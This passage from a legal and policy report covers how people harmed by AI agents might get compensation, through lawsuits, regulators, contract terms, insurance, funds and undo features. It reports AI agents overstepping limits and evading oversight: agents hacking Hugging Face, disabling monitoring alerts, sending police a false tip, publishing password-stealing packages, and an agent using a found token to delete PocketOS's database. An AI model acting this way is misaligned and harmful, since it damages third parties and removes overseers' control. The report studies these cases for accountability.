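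It will be harder to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST cites AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but removing that defence does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the allegation that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's most useful evidence may be the order of events. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised program offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack. OpenAI could reply that knowing about a security problem is different from knowing that agents would break into another company.

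LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It is also seeking lawyers' fees, but not damages. The injunction would largely repeat existing law, but OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt of court if it disobeyed. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

If LASST wins, people whose data the agents accessed will get no money. But if they brought their own claims, they could cite a ruling that section 502 covers break-ins by a company's agents. They would have to prove some damage or loss, though section 502 sets no minimum like the $5,000 in the federal hacking law.

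### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. He also alleges that the company misled customers and the public about its safeguards. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

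OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta's first legal basis is the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike LASST, he doesn't have to show a loss of his own, and he can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only 80 incidents, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson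 for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, but those penalties did not compensate the women who had the implants.

Bonta's second basis is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The remedy is abatement, which means removing the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The order could make homes safer, but it did not compensate children already poisoned by lead.

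Risky AI testing differs greatly from lead paint, and courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it thought the state had extended the doctrine too far. OpenAI can also argue that it has already dealt with the danger by isolating its tests better and adding monitoring. Bonta's answer is that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

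The suit might win partial refunds for subscribers misled by OpenAI's safety promises, because restitution returns money that a company improperly obtained. People whose data the agents accessed would get no restitution if they had never paid OpenAI. Lena would have a similar problem if the state sued the travel company, because she paid the hotel. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits. Under a 2023 California law, that money would go into a fund for victims of consumer fraud, but it is unclear whether anyone affected by this attack would qualify.

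Both suits are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true. Four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. They seek only an injunction, which would freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations echo earlier claims against Meta. Those suits mainly concern alleged harm to people who used ChatGPT, so they may not help strangers whom an agent harms.

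### What the FTC can and cannot refund

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson thinks companies are responsible for what their agents do. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that describing agents as if they were people was a way for companies to avoid liability. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson wants to enforce existing law before considering new powers. Reports the following week confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

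Ferguson's comparison works well when an agent follows instructions, but less well when it does something nobody asked for, as in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can still act if the company deceived consumers about its safeguards or if its practices were unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended the harm.

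Even when the FTC wins, it may be unable to get victims their money back. A lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the part of the FTC Act the agency had used allowed injunctions but not refunds.

The FTC has two other main ways to get refunds. If a company breaks a specific FTC rule or certain consumer laws, the agency can ask a court for refunds directly. Otherwise, it usually has to win a case in its own administrative system first. It must then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

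The direct route can return a lot of money. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent. Refunds were possible because a specific law covers online subscriptions. That law might also cover an AI agent that signs people up without their consent. No comparable rule covers an agent that cancels strangers' hotel rooms, so Lena would probably depend on the slower route.

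### The false police tip

In early October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a false tip during testing. The tip concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to a news report cited in the four nonprofits' lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If such a tip named an innocent person, police might question or arrest that person, who might never learn that software had sent the tip.

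On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It warned that delays and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", as Stanciuc reports. AI companies have good reasons to stay on good terms with the administration, so some victims may get help faster than they would through a court. But only a law could give the innocent person a new right to sue if the company did nothing. The instruction to repair "any harm" also doesn't specify whether the company should just withdraw the tip or compensate the person for a night in jail.

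### Complaints and incident reports in the EU

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who has grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems. The complainant does not have to be a customer or prove a loss. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision by a certain date or to compensation.

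The GDPR gives people a stronger right than the AI Act does, because they can take a data protection authority to court if it ignores their complaint for three months. Lena should therefore complain to the data protection authority that the agent opened her booking record, even if she also complains under the AI Act.

Article 85 is also poorly suited to cases where the fault lies in a general-purpose model. The European Commission enforces the rules for those models, and the Act gives companies that build products on them, but not harmed individuals, a specific right to complain. Individuals can still write to the Commission, but it may not act.

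Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the definition might exclude most hacking. The Commission's non-binding guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but companies and courts don't have to follow them.

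OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. LawAI suspects that unclear rules may partly explain the difference. Its proposed changes to California's reporting law would also help victims, because developers would have to report a cyberattack by a model whether or not it caused harm, and preserve the evidence for five years.

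Incident reports go to regulators, who may not tell the people affected. California publishes only a combined annual summary. The GDPR's data breach rules are more useful because they require an organisation to tell people directly if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. Someone whose medical records an agent opened might learn of it that way, but a cancelled hotel booking would rarely qualify.

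### Class actions in the United States

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In most class actions for damages, the others are included unless they opt out. This turns 5,000 claims for $400 each into one claim for $2 million, which a lawyer may take on for a share of the money.

A judge must first certify the class. In a federal case for damages, the issues the victims share must outweigh the differences between them, and a class action must be better than separate lawsuits. Lena's group looks promising because the same missing safeguard let the agent cancel all their rooms. If a general-purpose agent harmed 5,000 people in 5,000 different ways, it would be much harder for them to sue as a class, because the court would have to examine each person's case. Some contracts also ban class actions, but Lena never agreed to such a contract with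 the travel company.

Class members in federal court must also have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The agency had sent these false alerts to businesses for only 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held that the others could not claim damages for the false alerts in their files. An agent's false note about a person might therefore not support a federal claim until somebody else sees it.

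A class action doesn't help people whose individual claims would fail, so if negligence law doesn't compensate Lena's purely financial loss, it won't compensate 5,000 such losses either. Laws that set a fixed payment avoid this problem. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, for example, lets people claim $500 for each illegal robocall without proving a financial loss. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under this law, although courts no longer have to follow its interpretation. Class action lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to sue a company whose agent phones thousands of strangers without permission.

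Suppose the travel company settles for $1 million. If the lawyers take 30% and running the settlement costs $50,000, then $650,000 is left, or $130 for each of the 5,000 victims. But many people never claim their share. The FTC's 2019 report *Consumers and Class Actions* found a median claims rate of 9% in settlements that required a claim form. At that rate, 450 people could each receive the full $400, and $470,000 would remain. Depending on the settlement, that money could go to the victims who claimed, to a charity or back to the company. The travel company knows whose rooms its agent cancelled, so the victims' lawyers should insist on automatic payments.

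### Consumer organisations in Europe

Under Directive (EU) 2020/1828, EU countries must let approved consumer organisations sue businesses that break certain EU laws and harm consumers as a group. These laws include the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's product liability rules. The lawsuits, called representative actions, can lead to an order to stop the illegal practice, a refund or compensation. An organisation could therefore sue on behalf of many people like Omar, whose family photos an agent deleted.

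The directive makes it easier to bring group claims but does not create a new right to compensation. Lena would still have to rely on the GDPR or national law to claim her $400. Nadia, the rejected job applicant, is probably not acting as a consumer when she looks for work, but she could ask a nonprofit to bring a complaint for her under the GDPR instead.

Countries can choose whether consumers have to sign up for a group lawsuit or are included automatically, but people living in another country must always sign up. The losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs, so a consumer organisation risks its own money and will choose its cases carefully.

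Group claims are even harder to bring in Britain. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), one claimant sought damages on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked in secret. The UK Supreme Court stopped the case because the claimant had not shown what damage each person had suffered.

### Does public enforcement fill the gap?

Public authorities can help people who don't know that an agent harmed them, because the authorities don't need a victim willing to sue and can demand documents before filing a case. California learned this way about more than 80 incidents that a single victim could hardly have discovered, three times as many as OpenAI had made public.

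Even so, these powers have limits. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations. An individual victim would have even less leverage to get information from the company.

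Authorities also choose which cases to pursue. A dramatic attack on a well-known AI company attracts attorneys general from across the country, while an agent that cancels 50 hotel rooms a year may attract none. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out is self-serving, but other companies have also reported losing control of agents. Priorities can also change with the people in charge. Ferguson opposed the FTC's 2024 case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency cancelled its order against the company in late 2025. Zweifel-Keegan describes Ferguson's statements about agents as part of a later shift, following the Hugging Face attack.

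Public enforcement rarely compensates strangers, who usually have not paid the defendant anything that a court could order it to return. It is much better at stopping a practice that would otherwise harm more people. Lena should still report the cancellation to her attorney general and the FTC, because reporting is free and many similar complaints could prompt an investigation.

A government victory can also make later private claims easier. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court let shareholders suing a company rely on a finding from the financial regulator's earlier case that the company had issued a misleading statement. If a court found in a government case that the travel company's safeguards were deceptive or inadequate, Lena might not have to prove it herself. But companies often settle without admitting anything, which leaves later victims with no finding to use.

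## What can stop a valid claim from being paid?

A contract may cap what the defendant owes, or a lawsuit may cost more than the claimant lost. Even a claimant who wins in court cannot collect from a defendant who has no money and no insurance.

### What users agree to

Contract terms mainly limit what the agent's own user can recover. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside Europe, limit the company's liability to the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the limit at six months' fees or $100. Suppose Maya, whose agent bought a $900 chair despite her $300 limit, pays $20 a month for it. Even if the provider was at fault, she could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's cap and $120 under Anthropic's. Loyal Agents, a research project that compared consumer terms in April 2026, found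 similar caps at Google ($200 or 12 months' fees) and xAI ($100 or the fees paid).

Both companies supply their services "as is", without promising that they work. Anthropic's terms on agents make the user responsible for all "Actions" the software takes, and the user acknowledges that these may not "operate as you intended".

OpenAI also requires arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still use a small claims court. They also give up the right to join a class action. Anthropic's terms contain no arbitration clause or class action ban, but they require all disputes to go to courts in San Francisco, so someone in Ohio with a claim over a chair would have to sue far from home.

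An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI asks only businesses for one, while Anthropic also asks consumers for one in its American terms. Suppose the agent that deleted Omar's family photos was an Anthropic product his sister used under those terms. If Omar sued Anthropic and won, the company could try to recover the damages and its lawyers' fees from her.

### Why strangers are mostly free of these terms

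A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so Omar's sister cannot sign away his claim. But OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim relating to its services, so the company could try to use it against a victim who has his own ChatGPT account, even if the account had nothing to do with the incident.

In 2024, Disney tried to force a man into arbitration after he sued over his wife's death from an allergic reaction to a meal at a restaurant in its Florida resort. Disney argued that he had agreed to arbitration when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service, then dropped the argument after public criticism. Courts don't always accept such arguments. In *Revitch v. DIRECTV* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to let DIRECTV rely on an arbitration clause that a customer had signed with a mobile phone company years before the two companies had the same owner.

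### Terms that courts will not enforce

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it causes a significant imbalance against them, contrary to good faith. This probably explains why OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply the $100 cap only to business use and let consumers sue in their local courts under their own country's law.

For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026), pairs of readers answered 59 questions about the terms that six AI services offer consumers in the EU. All six services made users liable for the AI's output, including when third parties complain, and none accepted liability for it. The paper considers this potentially unfair because users can neither see nor control how the model works. This argument is reasonable, but a court would have to judge each term separately.

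Pandit and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law. A company that targets consumers in an EU country cannot use such a clause to take away the protections that country's law guarantees them. The researchers think that EU law lets the French company Mistral insist on French courts for all EU consumers. That seems wrong, because consumers can normally sue at home if a company directs its business there.

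In the UK, Anthropic caps its liability to consumers at £100 or six months' fees, except for death or injury caused by its negligence, which the Consumer Rights Act 2015 would not allow it to cap. The Act requires other limits to be fair, so a court might refuse to apply the £100 cap to a £900 loss. A clause forcing a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less is automatically unfair.

American law favours companies much more. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce arbitration clauses on the ground that they banned class actions. California does stop companies from limiting their liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and its courts generally won't enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence. Neither rule helps Maya if the provider was merely careless. The AI LEAD Act would stop developers and deployers from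 unreasonably limiting their liability, but it is still a bill.

### Does Section 230 cover what an agent writes?

Scott Shambaugh, whom an AI agent attacked in a blog post, never agreed to any terms with the agent's deployer. If he sued for defamation, the obstacle might instead be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a website that only hosted the post would have a strong defence.

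The defence works less well for an AI company, because the law does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A company whose model wrote the accusation seems to fit that description. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it should not protect text generated by AI.

The company could reply that its model is a neutral tool and that the deployer's instructions produced the text. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content illegal. Under that test, this defence would be weak if the deployer sent only short messages and the model generated the accusations. It would be stronger if the agent had copied a false claim word for word from another website.

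Section 230 also protects users, so the deployer might try the same defence and argue that the developer's model provided the text. If both defences succeeded, nobody would be responsible for the article, and a judge would be reluctant to accept that. Courts have not settled whether these defences work. They would not affect Lena's claim over the $400 hotel room an agent cancelled, because cancelling a booking is not publishing.

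### What it costs to bring a claim

In 2013, the National Center for State Courts estimated that taking a car accident case through trial cost each side a median of $43,000 in fees for lawyers and experts. That is more than 100 times Lena's loss, and prices have risen since. In American courts, even the winner normally pays their own lawyer.

Small claims courts solve much of this problem. In California, an individual can claim up to $12,500, and filing a claim for $400 costs $30. Lawyers generally cannot represent either side at the hearing, so Lena would not have to argue against the travel company's lawyers. But if she loses, she cannot appeal.

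Other countries have similar procedures. Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada in an online British Columbia tribunal that handles claims of up to C$5,000. In England, the small claims procedure covers most claims up to £10,000, and the loser usually does not have to pay the winner's lawyers. The EU has a mainly written procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000.

These procedures work best when the facts are simple. Omar's claim is harder because he may need an expert to explain how a safer agent would have kept his photos. Expert Institute, a company that finds expert witnesses, has put the average fee an expert charges for reviewing a case at $356 an hour. Ten hours of review would cost $3,560, which could easily exceed what a court thinks the photos were worth.

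For larger losses, an American claimant can often hire a lawyer for a contingency fee, which is usually about a third of the money recovered and nothing if the lawyer loses. A lawyer might take a $200,000 injury case because the fee would be about $67,000. The fee on a $30,000 loss would be only $10,000, much less than a trial costs. Someone with a loss of that size is in a worse position than Lena, because the claim is too big for small claims court and won't interest a lawyer unless the defendant is likely to settle early.

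An ombudsman can be cheaper still. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, and its decision binds the financial company if the consumer accepts it. Maya could use it in a dispute with a British bank over her agent's payment. It would not help Omar, because he is not complaining about a financial company.

### Defendants in other countries

Suing a foreign company adds obstacles. An American court can hear the case only if the company has enough connection with the state where the claimant sues. The claimant must also formally deliver the court papers to the company. In China, delivery has to go through a government authority and often takes months. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would require foreign developers to name a US resident to receive court papers before they offer an AI system in the United States.

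That would speed up the start of a case, but the claimant would still have to collect the money. If the company has no assets in the claimant's country, a court in a country where it does have assets must agree to enforce the judgment. The Hague Judgments Convention makes enforcement easier between the EU and the UK, but its main rule for torts covers only death, physical injury and damage to physical property, not purely financial losses like Lena's. The United States has signed the convention but had not ratified it when the UK joined in July 2025.

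### A $200,000 injury and a defendant with $5,000

A defendant is "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay what they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, shows that people who cannot pay for an accident also have too little reason to prevent it, so victims face a higher risk of harm as well as unpaid claims.

Suppose Ben, a hobbyist with $5,000 in assets and no insurance, runs an AI agent that could tamper with his building's heating and seriously burn a neighbour. The injury would cost the neighbour $200,000. Ben could spend $300 a year on a precaution that would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1%. Assume first that he is strictly liable.

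| Average yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the neighbour | 1% × $200,000 = $2,000 | 0.1% × $200,000 = $200 |
| The precaution | $0 | $300 |
| **Total for everyone** | **$2,000** | **$500** |
| What Ben pays in compensation | 1% × $5,000 = $50 | 0.1% × $5,000 = $5 |
| **Total for Ben** | **$50** | **$305** |

The precaution saves $1,500 a year overall but costs Ben an extra $255, so he has no financial reason to take it. If the accident happens, the neighbour gets at most $5,000, or 2.5% of the loss. Bankruptcy could reduce that further, since American law lets people keep some belongings and usually cancels debts from accidents caused by carelessness.

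Ben may also use the agent when he shouldn't. Suppose it is worth $400 a year to him. Its total cost is $500 even with the precaution, so he shouldn't run it. But his own cost is only $50, so he keeps it running.

Shavell found that negligence law makes the problem slightly milder. If Ben takes the precaution and a court considers that careful enough, he owes nothing, so the precaution removes his entire 1% risk of losing his assets. The $300 precaution would then be worth taking if he had more than $30,000, compared with about $33,300 under strict liability. With only $5,000, he would skip it under either rule.

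Companies can be judgment-proof too. A start-up may have little money, and a larger business can run its agents through a subsidiary with few assets. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who misuse AI may be unable to pay, which raises the question of whether developers should also be liable. A large developer can pay the neighbour in full and is better able to fix the agent, but the neighbour would still need a legal claim against it.

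### What ordinary insurance covers

If Ben had home or renters' insurance, his insurer might pay his neighbour's claim. These policies often cover at least $100,000 for injuries the policyholder accidentally causes, but they usually exclude business activities.

Most American businesses rely on commercial general liability insurance, which covers injury to people, damage to physical property, and certain other wrongs such as defamation. Standard policies don't count electronic data as physical property, so this insurance would not normally pay for Omar's photos. It wouldn't pay for Lena's purely financial loss either. The law firm Fenwick explains that other policies have filled some of these gaps: cyber insurance could cover a data breach involving AI, and technology errors-and-omissions insurance could cover liability for faulty software.

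### The AI exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. Another removes cover for injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work. The narrowest, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

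The exclusions define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including code, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a large language model fits that definition, even if it causes harm by pressing buttons rather than writing text.

In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over when harm "arises out of" AI. Suppose a landlord's AI agent overheats the water, and a tenant is burned because a plumber had disabled a safety valve. The insurer would say the injury arose out of the agent's action, while the landlord would blame the valve. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, which would help the insurer here, but they also tend to interpret exclusions in favour of the policyholder.

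It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, though some might charge more for AI risks instead. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, did not know how many insurers were using them. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but his company would benefit if they did.

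The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management insurance. The exclusion applies to any use of AI, not just generative AI. Many other policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputes over whether those policies cover it.

If the landlord's insurance policy excludes the claim, the landlord still owes the tenant the same amount. A large property company can pay from its own funds, but a small landlord may go bankrupt. In the UK, a victim can claim directly from an insolvent defendant's insurer, but the insurer can still refuse to pay if the policy excludes the claim.

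### New policies for AI agents

Some insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The policy addresses cases that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out. Existing cyber insurers are also changing their policies, because they wrote their definitions of a hack before AI agents became common (Claims Journal, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*).

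Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). This could help victims more than insurance alone, because the insurer would lose money whenever its monitoring failed.

Testudo's policy might pay for Lena's room, because it covers a third party's financial loss from negligent errors in AI output. The travel company could buy the policy if another company supplied its agent, but Testudo does not insure companies that develop or customise AI systems for sale. The policy also covers only claims made while it is in force. If a victim needs two years to find out whose agent caused the harm, the company may have cancelled the policy by then.

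### Should insurance be compulsory?

Ben has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. His neighbour's average yearly loss is $2,000, so an insurer would have to charge Ben at least that much if he took no precaution. For Ben, the policy would protect only his $5,000, and without it he expects to pay $50 a year.

If the law required insurance, the neighbour would be paid. Ben would also have a reason to take care if the insurer could check for the precaution. It might then charge him $200 plus its own costs instead of $2,000, so spending $300 on the precaution would save him $1,800 in premiums. If the insurer could not check, Ben would pay the same premium with or without the precaution, and he would again have no reason to take it.

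Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and compare it with car insurance. But many American states require drivers to carry only about $25,000 of cover for each injured person, and a similar minimum for AI agents would leave Ben's neighbour with most of the loss. Governments would also struggle to enforce an insurance requirement against people who run open-source agents at home.

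Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and an update can suddenly change how an agent behaves. They also face the risk that many agents fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 people like Ben, each with a 1% chance per year of a $200,000 claim. If the accidents are unrelated, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $20 million, and will almost never see more than 130. If all the agents instead use the same model, with a 1% chance per year that one flaw makes them all fail, the average cost is still $20 million a year. But in the year they fail, the insurer owes $2 billion, and it may go bankrupt before paying most of the victims.

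Weil and colleagues warn that the worst AI accidents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which may be more than insurers can cover. For risks too large to insure, they propose larger punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Courts could award these after smaller accidents or near misses, before a catastrophe leaves the developer unable to pay.

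### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay victims without deciding who was at fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares such funds with ordinary lawsuits and with giving companies immunity in return for audits and openness. Immunity alone would leave a person like Omar with nobody to sue, so it is hard to justify without a fund to pay him.

Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau is a useful model because it compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. Motor insurers fund it through a levy. A similar fund for AI agents could pay Ben's neighbour the $195,000 that Ben cannot, or compensate someone attacked by an agent with no known owner.

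A flat levy on AI companies would be one simple way to finance the fund, but careful companies would pay as much as careless ones, which would weaken the incentive to prevent harm. The fund could partly restore that incentive by recovering money from defendants who were at fault and can pay.

A compensation fund would also need a way to recognise genuine claims. The US vaccine injury programme uses a table of injuries and how soon after vaccination they normally appear. A person whose injury matches the table does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. AI agents can do so many different things that no similar table would cover them all, and a fund that accepted any cancelled booking as proof of harm by an agent would attract false claims.

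## Which design features make recourse possible?

Insurance and compensation funds matter only after a harmed person has noticed the harm, found someone responsible and proved a claim. Whether the person gets that far depends a good deal on the design of the agent or the website it acted on.

| Step | Feature that helps | What the harmed person gets | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | A visible notice and a contact route | A message that an AI agent did this, with a reference number and someone to ask | It can't reach a person whose address nobody has |
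| Finding who is responsible | An agent identifier | A link from the action to a person or company | That person may not be the one at fault |
| Having a legal claim | Limited permissions and recorded approvals | Evidence that someone allowed the action or failed to enforce a limit | It doesn't make a purely financial loss recoverable |
| Proving the claim | An audit trail | The order of events | The defendant usually holds it |
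| Collecting the money | Insurance or a bond, which is money set aside in advance for claims | Payment even if the deployer has nothing | The policy may exclude AI, or the bond may be too small |

If an early feature is missing, the later ones can be useless. A perfect log of the gym cancellation would not have helped someone who thought a glitch had caused it.

Undoing the harm is often better than all of this, because the harmed person then needs no defendant, log or insurer.

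### Four ways to undo an action

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for building agents around the ability to undo their actions. They argued that people often find it much easier to judge a result than to check an agent's plan in advance, so an agent could act first if its user could reverse the result. For actions that nobody can reverse, they proposed "damage confinement", or limiting beforehand how much harm the agent can do. For example, a user might let it read emails but not send them.

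Delayed execution is the simplest way to make an action reversible. The system accepts a request but carries it out only after a set time, and until then someone can cancel it. The delay has to be long enough for the affected person to hear about the action, so it does little for strangers unless they are notified.

Staging puts the agent's changes into a draft, so that a human can review the changes before they take effect. It suits an agent that reorganises a company's files, but not one that has to buy a concert ticket within seconds.

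A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares these actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. An agent that had booked a flight and a hotel but couldn't get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight, though the traveller might still have to pay a cancellation fee.

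Restoring a backup can destroy what people have done since it was saved. If an agent damages Omar's shared photo folder on Monday and he adds 50 pictures on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's copy deletes the new pictures. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). Restoring the whole file erased a later edit every time. Merging the versions kept the edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but if both changes were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

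### Which actions nobody can undo

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an action is fully reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state, the agent's side can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The gym cancellation was not fully reversible because the booking system let Andrew's agent remove a stranger but not put them back.

They sort actions into five classes, shown here with invented examples.

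| Class | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a class timetable | Go ahead |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Booking a room that the hotel will refund for a small fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Cancelling a stranger's place, which only the gym's staff can restore | Ask every time |
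| Irreversible | Publishing an accusation | Never do it without a human's permission |

Disclosure is the clearest case of an irreversible act. A website could take down the article that attacked Scott Shambaugh, but people would already have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi rated how hard it is to undo the effects of 536 tools that agents can use. They found that about 62% of the tools change nothing, but classed 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. These ratings are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, only about half stayed the same, and nearly all the others moved to a class for effects that are harder to undo.

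An agent could refuse to do anything it can't reverse. Kang and colleagues tested software that blocks an action unless it finds a good enough way to undo it. In simulated customer service work, average scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of AI model and industry. Most of the weaker models did better at airline tasks. But the model that scored highest on those tasks without the software fell from 0.66 to 0.54 out of 1 with it, and its retail score fell by more than half. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, but they suggest that blocking every irreversible action makes a capable agent much less useful.

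*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back the information an agent has gathered, but the agent's effects on the outside world may be permanent. Rolling back only the agent's memory can be risky, because an agent with no record of a payment may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's memory and working environment together and keeps notes from the failed attempt, but no such system can remove a message that has already reached someone else's inbox.

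### How PocketOS lost its data and got it back

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its main database in nine seconds. Crane, the company's founder, describes the cause in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the system when it hit a login problem. It found an access token (a long password for software) in an unrelated file. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

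Jer Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could also delete data. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older route the agent used deleted data immediately. The backups also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Neither the customers nor the firms had chosen the agent. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails.

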